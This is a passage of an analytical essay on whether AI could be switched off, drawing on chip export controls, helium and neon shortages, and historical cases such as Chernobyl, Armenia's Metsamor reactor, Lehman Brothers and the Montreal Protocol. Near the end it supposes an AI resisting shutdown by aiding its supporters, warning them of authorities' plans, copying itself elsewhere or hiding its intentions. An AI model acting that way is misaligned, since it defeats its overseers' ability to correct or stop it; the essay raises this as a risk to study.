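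That comparison somewhat understates the American lead, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. Having fewer chips also limits how many customers a laboratory can serve, which a test of the model's ability doesn't measure. The gap is also small partly because American AI kept advancing. Chinese developers can read American research, and American companies accuse some of them of training on American models' answers. If every country stopped at the same time, no one would have a leader to learn from.

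The chip controls therefore never cut off the supply completely, and we can't tell from them what a complete cutoff would do. They are better evidence about enforcement. Chips are small, valuable and numerous, and the United States struggled to keep them from determined buyers even though one American company designed most of them.

### The machine China could not buy

Restrictions on ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines have been much stricter. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. The machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips, which fit in a suitcase, because each one weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it.

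Chinese fabs have had to make their best chips on older machines by printing one layer in several passes. This takes longer and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine had not yet made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

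If they are right, one company's refusal to sell will have held back China, a large, rich and determined country, for about 11 years. No other case here comes so close to a working chokepoint. But the refusal took many years to limit which chips China could make for itself, and it did not turn off any chips.

The October 2022 rules also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. Within days, American equipment makers had pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips. YMTC later laid off staff, and further sanctions made it harder to expand. But about a year after the engineers left, it was selling one of the most advanced storage chips in the world. Its own staff had evidently learned enough to carry on. This is one company making one type of chip, but it suggests that losing outside experts may slow a fab rather than stop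 it, at least while the remaining workers are skilled and want to keep it running.

### Neon, quartz and helium

Fabs have also lost raw materials, and three of these shocks were large.

| Material | What stopped | Share of world supply | How long | Silicon wafer shipments afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Two Ukrainian purifiers, March 2022 | About half of chip-grade neon | No early return | Record for the full year 2022 |
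| Quartz | Two mining companies in North Carolina, September 2024 | 70–90% of the purest quartz | About two weeks before restarting | Roughly level in the next quarter |
| Helium | Qatar's exports, from March 2026 | About 30% | At least eight months | Up 13.4% on the year by the third quarter of 2026 |

Wafer shipments are a rough measure of chip output, because nearly every chip is made from a silicon wafer. They include wafers for all kinds of chips, and could rise for a while if fabs were just stockpiling them.

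The lasers in older lithography machines, which still print most layers of even the newest chips, use neon. Two companies that purified it, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and prices rose many times over. But chipmakers had built up stocks and found other suppliers after prices jumped in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Chinese producers also sold them more neon after the invasion. According to Tom's Hardware, the shortage led South Korea to diversify its supplies. By October 2022, the memory maker SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from Korean producers. Wafer shipments fell in 2023, but by then neon was no longer scarce and customers were buying fewer phones and computers.

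Quartz comes much closer to being a chokepoint. Wafer makers melt silicon in bowls made of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from around the town of Spruce Pine. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the area and cut its power, roads and railway. Both mining companies stopped work. Sibelco, one of the two, resumed production about two weeks later. Customers had months of stock, so the interruption was too short to show what would happen if the supply ended permanently.

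### Eight months without Qatar's helium

The helium supply shock has outlasted the stocks in many warehouses. Fabs use helium to cool chips during manufacturing, and no other gas can do this at an acceptable price. Producers extract helium from natural gas. On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, the industrial complex where Qatar extracts its helium, and production there stopped two days later. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked shipments.

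Many observers expected chipmaking to suffer. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* estimated that the loss would affect fabs in a matter of weeks. The war had also trapped about 200 special helium containers, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, which quoted the industry consultant Phil Kornbluth: "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore".

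It had not arrived by November. After ten weeks, G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights found no measurable effect on chip sales or production (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, 2026). SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, counted 3,573 million square inches of wafers shipped in the second quarter, 7.4% more than a year earlier. Shipments rose to 3,756 million in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). Chip revenue rose faster, by 24.1% in three months, to $517.7 billion, as Chen (2026) reports in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, but revenue is a poor guide to output because a memory shortage had pushed up prices.

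Output might have grown even faster with plenty of helium, and small firms may have had trouble that these totals don't show. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota has restricted its deliveries. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist Marketplace interviewed, had not heard of any company closing a plant.

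Chipmakers escaped the helium shortage mainly because they could outbid almost every other user. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, according to an analyst at the credit-rating company Moody's interviewed for Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. The 70% of supply that remained was nearly three times what they needed. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the shock to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of the year. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) describes a range of other industries that were affected by the shortage seven months after it began.

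Recycling and storage helped too. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson, so a tank that would last one month without recycling lasts five to ten months. Underground caverns hold more helium than chipmakers use in a year. The gas company Air Products drew on its cavern in Texas to keep supplying customers.

Even the most exposed buyers found new sources. In 2025, Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). According to Wang (2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*), the United States had become the leading source of such gases for all three countries by July 2026. A country can depend heavily on one supplier and still replace it within months if another supplier has the material and is willing to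 sell it.

Trying to stop AI by making a material scarce would probably hurt others first, because the customers with the least money lose out first in a shortage and AI developers are among the richest. This happened with memory chips in 2026, when SEMI's figures rose on strong demand from AI while high memory prices held back sales of phones and personal computers. Similarly, a partial cut in helium would probably affect hospitals' scanners long before it affected AI.

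### One source or all of them

In October 2026, the American official Audrey Robertson explained why the government had put helium on its list of critical materials, saying it "could be a single point of failure" (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Her remark is consistent with eight months in which chip output grew, because she was talking about helium in general, which fabs cannot do without, and the war had removed only one of its sources.

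Almost every helium producer in the world would have to join an embargo before it forced fabs to close. By Hutcheson's figures, Qatar produced 33% of the world's helium in 2025, and the United States and Canada together produced 46%. If North America had also refused to sell, the remaining 21% would have been slightly less than the quarter that chipmakers use, and fabs could probably have closed that gap with more recycling. If nearly all producers did join, the caverns might still keep fabs going for another year if their owners agreed to release the gas.

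The mining ban reduced world mining only briefly because it applied in one country. By a rough calculation, a national AI ban could also have a short-lived effect. If the United States switched off all its AI data centres, other countries would still have 28% of the world's current capacity. If chipmakers kept up the recent pace of 2.6-fold growth a year and sent every new chip to those countries, they would match today's world capacity in about seven months, about as long as Bitcoin mining took to recover. If China alone stopped, the rest of the world would replace its 10% share in five or six weeks.

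The United States could do much more, however, because American companies design most AI chips. If it also stopped them from selling abroad, other countries would have to rely on the chips they already had and on much smaller producers such as Huawei. China did not have comparable control over mining in 2021. Chinese companies made most of the machines, but the government let them keep exporting. An American shutdown that covered chip sales would therefore hinder AI far more than the mining ban hindered Bitcoin.

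### Accidents and refusals

After an accident, nearly everyone involved tries to restore the supply. Qatar wanted to sell its helium, its customers wanted to buy it, and rival producers were glad to take its place. Sibelco's managers wanted to reopen their quartz plants. When a strong earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. The earthquake was the closest the world has come to testing the loss of its most important fabs, and the disruption was brief because thousands of skilled people rushed to restore production.

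If those people refused to help, the outcome would be different. A fab whose engineers stayed at home after an earthquake might not reopen at all. The resilience of chipmaking in these accidents is therefore weak evidence that it could survive a refusal by its own suppliers and staff. It is much better evidence about what happens when only one supplier refuses, because the other suppliers respond as they do after an accident, by selling more.

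Russia and China both withheld helium in 2026 to keep their own industries supplied. Russia restricted exports in April, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, takes the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last. In a worldwide shutdown, both governments would have to let those industries run short, and nothing they did in 2026 suggests that they would find that easy.

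Refusing to supply also becomes less effective the longer it lasts, unless the supplier is very hard to replace. South Korea learned to make neon, and the American controls gave Huawei customers it might never have won from Nvidia. In Mohseni's bargaining model, using leverage can make the other side more independent and leave less leverage for next time. The ban on extreme-ultraviolet machines has held up best, but it also gave China the reason to start building its own.

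Another weakness of deliberate cuts is that, unlike accidents, they often come with warning, so buyers can stockpile. In 2023, Chinese internet companies worried that the United States would tighten its export rules, and they ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most for delivery the following year. Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the controls of December 2024. If governments spent months negotiating a halt to chip sales, AI developers would have those months to stockpile chips.

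## History: dangerous systems that stayed on, and some that were switched off

Outsiders or accidents caused most supply cuts in computing, so those cuts are weak evidence about whether a society would choose to stop a system it depends on. Six cases from outside computing are better evidence, because in each one people knew that a system was dangerous and had some means of stopping it. Three systems stayed on: the surviving reactors at Chernobyl, the Metsamor nuclear plant in Armenia, and the large American financial firms that the government rescued in 2008. People stopped the other three: air traffic over the United States on 11 September 2001, production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Japan's nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident.

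### Fourteen more years at Chernobyl

One of the four reactors at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The accident drove 180,000 people from their homes and spread fallout across Eastern Europe and Scandinavia. The other three reactors shared its basic design, known as RBMK, and later went back into service.

Ukraine's parliament planned to close the Chernobyl nuclear station in 1995, then brought the date forward to 1993 after a fire in Reactor 2 in October 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Then the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia, which supplied more than 80% of Ukraine's oil and gas, began raising its prices towards world levels, and Ukraine's economy shrank. In October 1993, about two months before the deadline, parliament voted 221 to 38 to keep the station open for as long as was technically feasible.

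The Los Angeles Times' *Energy-Strapped Ukraine Keeps Chernobyl Open* (1993) reports that the same parliament had based its earlier decision on extensive evidence that RBMK reactors were unsafe. The environment minister still wanted the station closed by the following spring, but the energy minister replied that Chernobyl could supply the whole Kyiv region through the winter.

Ukraine's need for power only partly explains this vote, though it is the usual explanation. Chernobyl's two working reactors produced 5% of the country's electricity in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Is Due to Be Closed by the Year 2000*. John Surrey, an energy specialist at the University of Sussex, chaired an international panel on replacing them, which found that Ukraine had enough power stations even in the depths of winter. *The Chernobyl game* (Ince, 1997) reports that the frequent power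 cuts came from a lack of fuel and spare parts. Stone & Webster, consultants who disagreed with Surrey's panel about whether to finish two new reactors, also calculated in *Least-Cost Electric Power System Development Analysis* (1998) that Ukraine's existing power stations could technically meet demand until about 2007 without Chernobyl.

Ukraine therefore had substitutes for Chernobyl but could hardly afford the fuel to run them. Nuclear fuel was also scarce, but Ukraine could barter for it. In 1993 the government was trying to trade the 1,600 Soviet nuclear warheads left on its territory for Russian fuel rods, and by 1997 private traders were obtaining fuel rods in exchange for canned beef.

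Foreign governments, whose citizens were also in danger but got none of the electricity, offered money to close Chernobyl. President Leonid Kuchma promised in April 1995 to close the station by 2000, and that December Ukraine signed an agreement with the European Commission and the G7, a group of rich democracies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries* lists $498 million in grants and $1.8 billion in loans, some of which still depended on feasibility studies. It also says that responsibility for nuclear safety lies exclusively with the state that operates the reactor, so the G7 could pay Ukraine to close the station but could not order it to.

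The people who would have to carry out the closure did not want it. The station employed about 6,000 people with few other prospects, and an American-funded laboratory meant to create new jobs for them had about 25 employees. The United States also paid for a heating plant that the site would need once its reactors had stopped. *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the local fire department delayed the plant's building permits because the station owed it money. American project staff said that the station's managers had made little effort to settle the dispute because they did not want the station to shut down. The station's director told GAO that it should stay open.

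Chernobyl's Reactor 1 closed in November 1996 because Ukraine lacked the means to replace its worn-out parts. In March 1999 the government retired Reactor 2, which had not run since the 1991 fire. On 14 December 2000, parliament asked for Reactor 3 to run until April. According to Nuclear Engineering International, President Kuchma dismissed the request as political games and the next day ordered the shutdown by video link. An operator then turned a key to shut the reactor down, according to the station's website, Chornobyl NPP. The two replacement reactors Ukraine had demanded were still unfinished, which suggests that the country had needed Chernobyl's electricity less than its officials claimed.

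Other countries also kept dangerous reactors running. GAO counted 25 Soviet-designed reactors that fell below Western safety standards and were too expensive to upgrade. Donors wanted them closed as early as possible, but all 25 were still in service in April 2000. By then, donors had contributed $1.9 billion to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions had estimated that replacing the worst reactors would cost about $21 billion.

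Some of the aid may even have delayed the reactors' closure. Safety experts from four European countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency told GAO that better equipment and training had encouraged operators to keep the reactors running. In 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernise plants the donors wanted shut. Partial safeguards on a dangerous AI system could have the same effect by making it look safe enough to keep.

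In 1993 Bulgaria accepted a $28 million grant and agreed to close four nuclear reactors by 1998 if it had found other sources of energy by then. It hadn't, and the reactors kept running. European Union membership was a larger reward and worked better. When the EU made closure a condition of joining, Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia all committed to closing some of their worst reactors by set dates.

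### Armenia turns a reactor back on

The Metsamor nuclear plant is the most informative of the six cases because people chose both to run it and to switch it off. In December 1988 an earthquake killed at least 25,000 people in Armenia, then a Soviet republic. The plant stood 75 kilometres from the epicentre and kept running undamaged, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Armenia*. But the public feared that the next earthquake might be closer, and by March 1989 both reactors had shut down.

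A fire in 1982 was another reason to worry about the plant. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Armenia Operating History* describes how it spread through the cable tunnels serving both reactors, cut the plant off from the grid and disabled the backup generators, while smoke entered the main control room.

Metsamor had produced about a third of Armenia's electricity. While the Soviet Union lasted, Armenia could replace that electricity by burning oil and gas from other republics. But in 1992, at the start of the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan and Turkey imposed a blockade, and saboteurs repeatedly damaged a new gas pipeline through Georgia. *Armenia travels the bumpy road to all-day electricity supply* (Sargsyan, Balabanyan and Hankinson, 2006) describes four years of brutal winters in which people had little more than two hours of electricity a day. Armenia relied almost entirely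 on hydroelectric power, which severely depleted Lake Sevan, a source of drinking and irrigation water.

In April 1993 the government decided to restart the newer of the two reactors. The reactor began supplying the grid in November 1995, six and a half years after it had closed. By late 1996 Armenians had electricity 24 hours a day, partly because the sabotage had also abated. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, observed at the time of the restart that the energy crisis had reversed the public opposition that forced the closure in 1989.

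The risk of an earthquake had not changed. The authorities planned some safety improvements before the restart but left many others, including new valves and control systems, for the following three or four years. The main change was that people would suffer more without the reactor, because they had other sources of power in 1989 but were living with blackouts by 1993.

Armenia has put off closing the plant ever since. It agreed to a closing date of 2004, according to GAO, and later set a new date of 2016. In September 2026 the prime minister discussed a further extension with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, according to World Nuclear News' *Armenia to make new nuclear decision 'in near future'* (2026). In November a minister said the plant would run until at least 2035 while the government considered proposals for a replacement, according to Horizon's *Armenia’s nuclear power plant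 to remain operational until at least 2035* (2026).

### Firms too big to fail

Unlike a reactor, a failing bank is dangerous because it may stop operating. Its lenders and trading partners would then lose money and might fail too. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015) defines a firm as too big to fail if its disorderly collapse would cause widespread, hard-to-contain disruption. The American government had no explicit policy of rescuing such firms before 2008, but it rescued several during the financial crisis.

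The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed first, in March 2008. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that most observers, including the heads of the Treasury and the central bank, then expected trouble at Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank. Regulators had six months to prepare before Lehman failed, but they had no way to wind down an investment bank except through ordinary bankruptcy.

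In September 2008, Barclays and Bank of America both considered buying Lehman. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy and the Financial Crisis*, they wanted the government to protect them against losses, as it had with Bear Stearns, and withdrew when the government refused. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that it would lend up to $85 billion to the insurance company AIG. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, later explained that AIG was so large and had so many trading partners that its failure would have intensified the run on banks around the world, according to Fortune's *Why the Fed saved AIG and not Lehman* (2010).

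Officials may not have chosen to let Lehman fail. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Bernanke told the commission of inquiry a loan was impossible because Lehman lacked the collateral to secure it, while Lehman's former chief executive said regulators had refused to help a firm they could have saved. The commission concluded that the government had decided against a rescue for a mixture of financial, political, practical and philosophical reasons.

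Of the six cases, Lehman's failure is the most like cutting off an input. The firm needed outside money and collapsed when nobody would supply it. The commission says the worst disruption of American markets since the Second World War began in those two days in September. Nobody can say how much of this Lehman caused, because banks had also lost hundreds of billions of dollars on mortgages. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports that a majority of the commission thought the government had added to the panic by rescuing some firms and not others.

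In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets regulators wind down large financial firms without an ordinary bankruptcy. Fortune reports that Bernanke argued regulators needed a credible way to make even the largest firms fail. In 2008, officials had to choose between an expensive rescue and a disorderly collapse. Authorities would face the same difficulty with a large AI system if they had the power to stop it but no plan for moving its users to something else.

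### Clearing the sky in three hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped American air traffic far more quickly on 11 September 2001. After hijackers had crashed two aircraft into the World Trade Center, controllers in New York stopped all departures in their region at 9:06 a.m., before there was a national order. A third aircraft hit the Pentagon at 9:37, and the FAA told all pilots in the air to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical. More than 4,500 aircraft were flying at the time. By 12:16 p.m. the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021). The trade publication AIN (2007) gives a later time of 2:07 p.m. for the last civilian landing.

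The FAA had never before closed the national airspace without planning to. Another article in AIN (2007) says the FAA's command centre improvised, using common sense and the best information available. Improvisation worked partly because the FAA's 17,500 controllers all worked for one organisation and were already in radio contact with the pilots. The pilots also had good reason to obey, because they were in danger themselves. And the order only brought forward landings that low fuel would have forced within hours.

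The two-day closure stopped roughly 80,000 flights, based on FlightGlobal's figure of about 40,000 scheduled departures on a normal day. The government allowed medical, military and police flights to continue, which spared some of the people a complete halt would have hurt most. It reopened the airspace to commercial aviation at 11 a.m. on 13 September, and most other kinds of flight resumed in stages over the next five days, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001). Airports had to adopt new security measures before flights could resume.

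Passengers had few good substitutes for a long flight, but most could wait two days. If the government had grounded all flights for two years, airlines would have gone bankrupt and many more people would have objected. A brief shutdown of AI might similarly be much easier to order than a permanent one, but it would help only if people could remove the danger before turning the systems back on.

### A chemical with few producers

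Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 scientists proposed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of an ozone hole over Antarctica, according to an OECD history. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the treaty came into force in 1989.

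The treaty at first required developed countries to cut their use of CFCs to 20% below its 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below by 1998, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The second deadline came 24 years after the first scientific warning. Later amendments covered more substances, brought the deadlines forward, and required countries to eliminate CFCs entirely.

No world government existed to order companies to stop, so Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) put pressure on countries that stayed out by restricting members' trade with them. A chemical company therefore could not escape the rules by moving production to a country outside the treaty and selling back to its old customers. China's ban on Bitcoin mining had no such trade restrictions, and miners shipped their machines abroad.

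The small number of producers also helped, but mainly because the largest came to favour regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont, the world's dominant producer, helped shape the treaty to serve its own economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and under international rules DuPont and a few competitors stood to gain new markets for more lucrative chemicals. The ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home also put pressure on the company.

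According to Falkner (2005), the speed of the phase-out also depended on how quickly the companies that used CFCs could convert their products to substitutes that the chemical companies developed. Consumers gave up very little, because they could still buy refrigerators.

Only a few companies make advanced chips, just as only a few made CFCs, but the chipmakers have much less to gain from a ban. DuPont could sell its customers another chemical for the same purpose. If governments banned the most capable AI, Nvidia and TSMC would have no obvious replacement product that earned as much. They might support rules that kept out new competitors without supporting a halt.

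Even this success was incomplete. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many ozone-destroying substances, warm the climate, so countries now have to phase them down too. Scientists also detected unexpected emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) recounts how the investigation that followed found weaknesses in the way the treaty deals with illegal production and trade. Secret CFC production leaves gas in the atmosphere that scientists can measure from far away. A secret AI system would be harder to identify, because many other things also use electricity and give off heat.

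### Japan's reactors wait for permission

Japan had 54 reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The reactors produced about 30% of the country's electricity. The authorities shut down most of the undamaged ones gradually, by keeping each one closed after it stopped for regular maintenance. Japan had no reactors running for a time in 2012. By January 2013 it had two running, both due for maintenance, according to Reuters' *Japan faces nuclear shutdown for second time since Fukushima* (2013).

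Japan's reactor shutdown was much easier to sustain than Chernobyl's. Chernobyl's last reactor kept running until Ukraine's president overrode parliament and ordered it to stop, whereas a Japanese reactor stayed off unless its owner could pass tough new safety checks and win over the local community. Opponents of a restart only had to delay it. If a rule required an AI system to be switched off at regular intervals and approved again before restarting, the system's critics would have the same advantage.

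Japan replaced the lost power mainly by burning more imported fuel. The reactors had produced around 300 terawatt-hours a year, and a gas-fired station uses about seven million British thermal units (BTU) of gas to produce one megawatt-hour. At the 2012 price of roughly $16 per million BTU, the gas to replace all of that power would have cost more than $30 billion a year, or about $250 per person. This estimate is rough, because coal and oil supplied part of the replacement and people also used less electricity. Reuters reported that fuel imports helped push Japan into a record trade deficit in 2012.

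Japan could afford this, but Armenia could not have bought enough fuel at any price while the blockade lasted. Japan was still bearing the cost in 2024, when it spent 10.7 trillion yen ($71 billion) on imported coal and liquefied natural gas, a tenth of its total import bill, according to *Takaichi Plans to Restart Japan's Nuclear Reactors*. That figure includes fuel the country would have needed anyway.

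Japan has gradually restarted 15 reactors, with a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association. The latest, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, entered commercial operation on 16 April 2026. It belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO first tried to restart it in January, but an alarm interrupted the attempt after a few hours. Only 33 of the original 54 reactors are still operable, so the shutdown became permanent for many of the others.

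Toyoshi Fuketa, a former head of Japan's nuclear regulator, told E&E News that the war in Ukraine had been one of the strongest influences on the debate about restarting reactors, because Japan relied on imported energy, including Russian gas. The war with Iran has strengthened the case further, according to the same article, *As wars throttle gas, Japan is embracing nuclear*. AI is another reason, and by June 2026 the government was planning to replace up to 14 old reactors, partly because it expected data centres to need more electricity, according to Energy Connects' *Japan Aims to Replace Up to 14 Atomic Power Reactors by 2050s*.

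### Which conditions made the difference?

The table compares the decisions on five conditions that might make a shutdown easier. Metsamor appears twice because its situation changed, and Lehman has its own row because the government rescued other firms but not Lehman.

| System | One authority could stop it | Affordable substitute | Short stop | Few producers or operators | Visible disaster first | Result |
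|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1993 | Yes | No, fuel too expensive | No | Yes | Yes | Ran until 2000 |
| Metsamor, 1989 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Earthquake, plant undamaged | Closed |
| Metsamor, 1993 | Yes | No | No | Yes | The same earthquake | Restarted in 1995 |
| AIG and other rescued firms, 2008 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes, other firms failing | Kept going |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes, Bear Stearns | Failed, with severe damage |
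| US airspace, 2001 | Yes | For some journeys | Yes, two days | No, thousands of aircraft | Yes | Closed, then reopened |
| CFCs, from 1987 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Ozone hole, seen by instruments | Phased out |
| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | Yes, with local consent | Yes, but expensive | No | Yes | Yes | Closed, 15 restarted |

Central authority did not determine which systems were switched off. Ukraine's parliament had full authority to close Chernobyl and voted not to, while CFCs were phased out even though nobody had authority over the world's producers. Central authority did make shutdowns much faster. The FAA needed hours, while the countries negotiating over CFCs needed years.

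A visible disaster did not guarantee a prompt shutdown either. Chernobyl was the worst nuclear accident in history, yet the plant kept operating for 14 more years. Disasters do seem to help people set a date for closure. A fire at Chernobyl in 1991 brought its closure date forward by two years, but by the time that date arrived, lawmakers were more worried about the winter. If an AI accident made people determined to shut systems down, that determination would probably fade unless the shutdown happened quickly.

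Systems in both groups often had few producers or operators. Chernobyl was a single station with a single owner, but that did not make it easier to close. The small number of CFC producers helped because those companies stood to profit from the phase-out. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the chokepoints in the chip supply chain, since a company that can stop AI may not want to.

The availability of an affordable substitute is the factor that best fits which systems were switched off and which stayed on. Every system that people deliberately switched off either had such a substitute or was off so briefly that people could wait. The systems that stayed on had no such substitute and would have been off too long for people to wait. Lehman is the exception because it shut down permanently without a substitute, but the damage was so great that it is hardly an argument for doing the same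 again.

The reasoning is circular if the only evidence that a substitute was impractical is that people refused to use it. Chernobyl is open to this objection, because Ukraine had enough power stations in 1993 and closed the last reactor in 2000 before its replacements were ready. Foreign money and the hope of better relations with the West probably mattered as much as electricity. Metsamor is stronger evidence, because the hardship of living with two hours of power a day was plain before the government made its decision. Japan supports the same conclusion, since its interest in restarting reactors grew as imported fuel became less secure.

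If substitutes matter this much, legal authority and control of chokepoints will be of little use unless there is another way to do AI's work after a shutdown. If the lock-in argument is right, these fallbacks will decay as people come to rely on AI. Armenia's fallback disappeared within about three years for reasons unrelated to its reactor, so a fallback that works when a government plans a shutdown may be gone by the time it is needed.

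### Six cases chosen by hand

These cases are famous rather than representative, so a different selection could make shutdowns look easier or harder. For example, regulators routinely withdraw unsafe medicines and ground faulty aircraft, while governments have let people keep buying cigarettes for decades after learning that they kill. The table also covers at most eight decisions, but five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so other explanations could fit the decisions equally well.

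Whether a system counts as having stayed on or been switched off depends on when one looks. Chernobyl eventually closed. Metsamor was off for six and a half years, so someone writing in 1994 would have counted it as a successful shutdown. By 2040, the shutdown of Japan's reactors may also look temporary.

Managers, employees and political allies could act to keep these systems running, but the systems themselves could not. At Chernobyl, a quarrel over fire permits was enough to slow the preparations for closure. An AI that wanted to stay on could help its supporters by writing their arguments, finding them money or warning them of what the authorities planned. It might also copy itself elsewhere, which a reactor cannot do. In this respect, the historical cases probably make switching off AI look easier than it would be.

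A greater danger could make a shutdown more likely. Armenians accepted some risk of a nuclear accident in return for light and heat. They might have endured more cold winters if they had believed the reactor could kill everyone on Earth. A government convinced that an AI system posed such a threat might accept losses that no government accepted in these cases.

People would have to be convinced that an AI was dangerous before they shut it down. The engineers who ran Chernobyl's other reactors knew what a reactor explosion looked like because they worked beside the remains of one. The theory that CFCs destroy ozone was controversial at first, but scientists could test it, and 11 years later they had evidence of a hole in the ozone layer. Experts still disagree about whether advanced AI would turn against people, and an AI that hid its intentions would prolong the disagreement. The closest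 parallel is the 2008 financial crisis, when outsiders could not see which firms were sound. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that this uncertainty fed the panic in which lenders pulled back from the whole market. People who could not tell a dangerous AI from a safe one might likewise try to shut down far more than they needed to, or argue about the evidence until it was too late to shut any down.

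## AI in use: attempts to withdraw it and what a shutdown would cost

Two attempts to take AI away from its users are more direct evidence on this question than reactors or banks. In 2026 the American government ordered its agencies to stop using models made by Anthropic, a leading AI company. In 2025 OpenAI removed a popular model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot, ChatGPT. None of these models was out of control, and in both cases users could switch to another AI. A shutdown of all AI would remove that option, so it would probably meet more resistance, unless people were badly frightened.

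### The order to drop Claude

Until early 2026, Anthropic's main model, Claude, was the only large language model publicly known to run on the American military's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. It was built into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude worked there more like a chatbot than an independent agent and had no connection to weapons.

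Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and had also become uneasy about relying on one supplier. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been involved. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, saw it as a threat to the military's access and warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as Ma (2026) recounts in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. The "whoa moment" came when Pentagon leaders realised they had no alternative if Claude stopped working during a fight.

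After negotiations failed on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to do so, as Ma (2026) reports in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Nextgov (2026) notes in *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* that Hegseth did not explain why such a risk could stay on classified networks for six more months.

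Most civilian agencies acted quickly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, lists what each did. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. The health department announced that it would disable Claude and, the following Monday, told employees to find out what depended on it.

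| User | When it stopped using Claude |
|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | The day of the order |
| Treasury | Within about a week |
| Maven Smart System | "Months" before September 2026, according to Michael |
| Pentagon as a whole | By early October, about seven months after the order |

Hours after the order, American forces attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *The US reportedly used Anthropic's AI for its attack on Iran*. Claude's tasks included intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The military would keep using Claude until it had a replacement, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee in Capital Brief.

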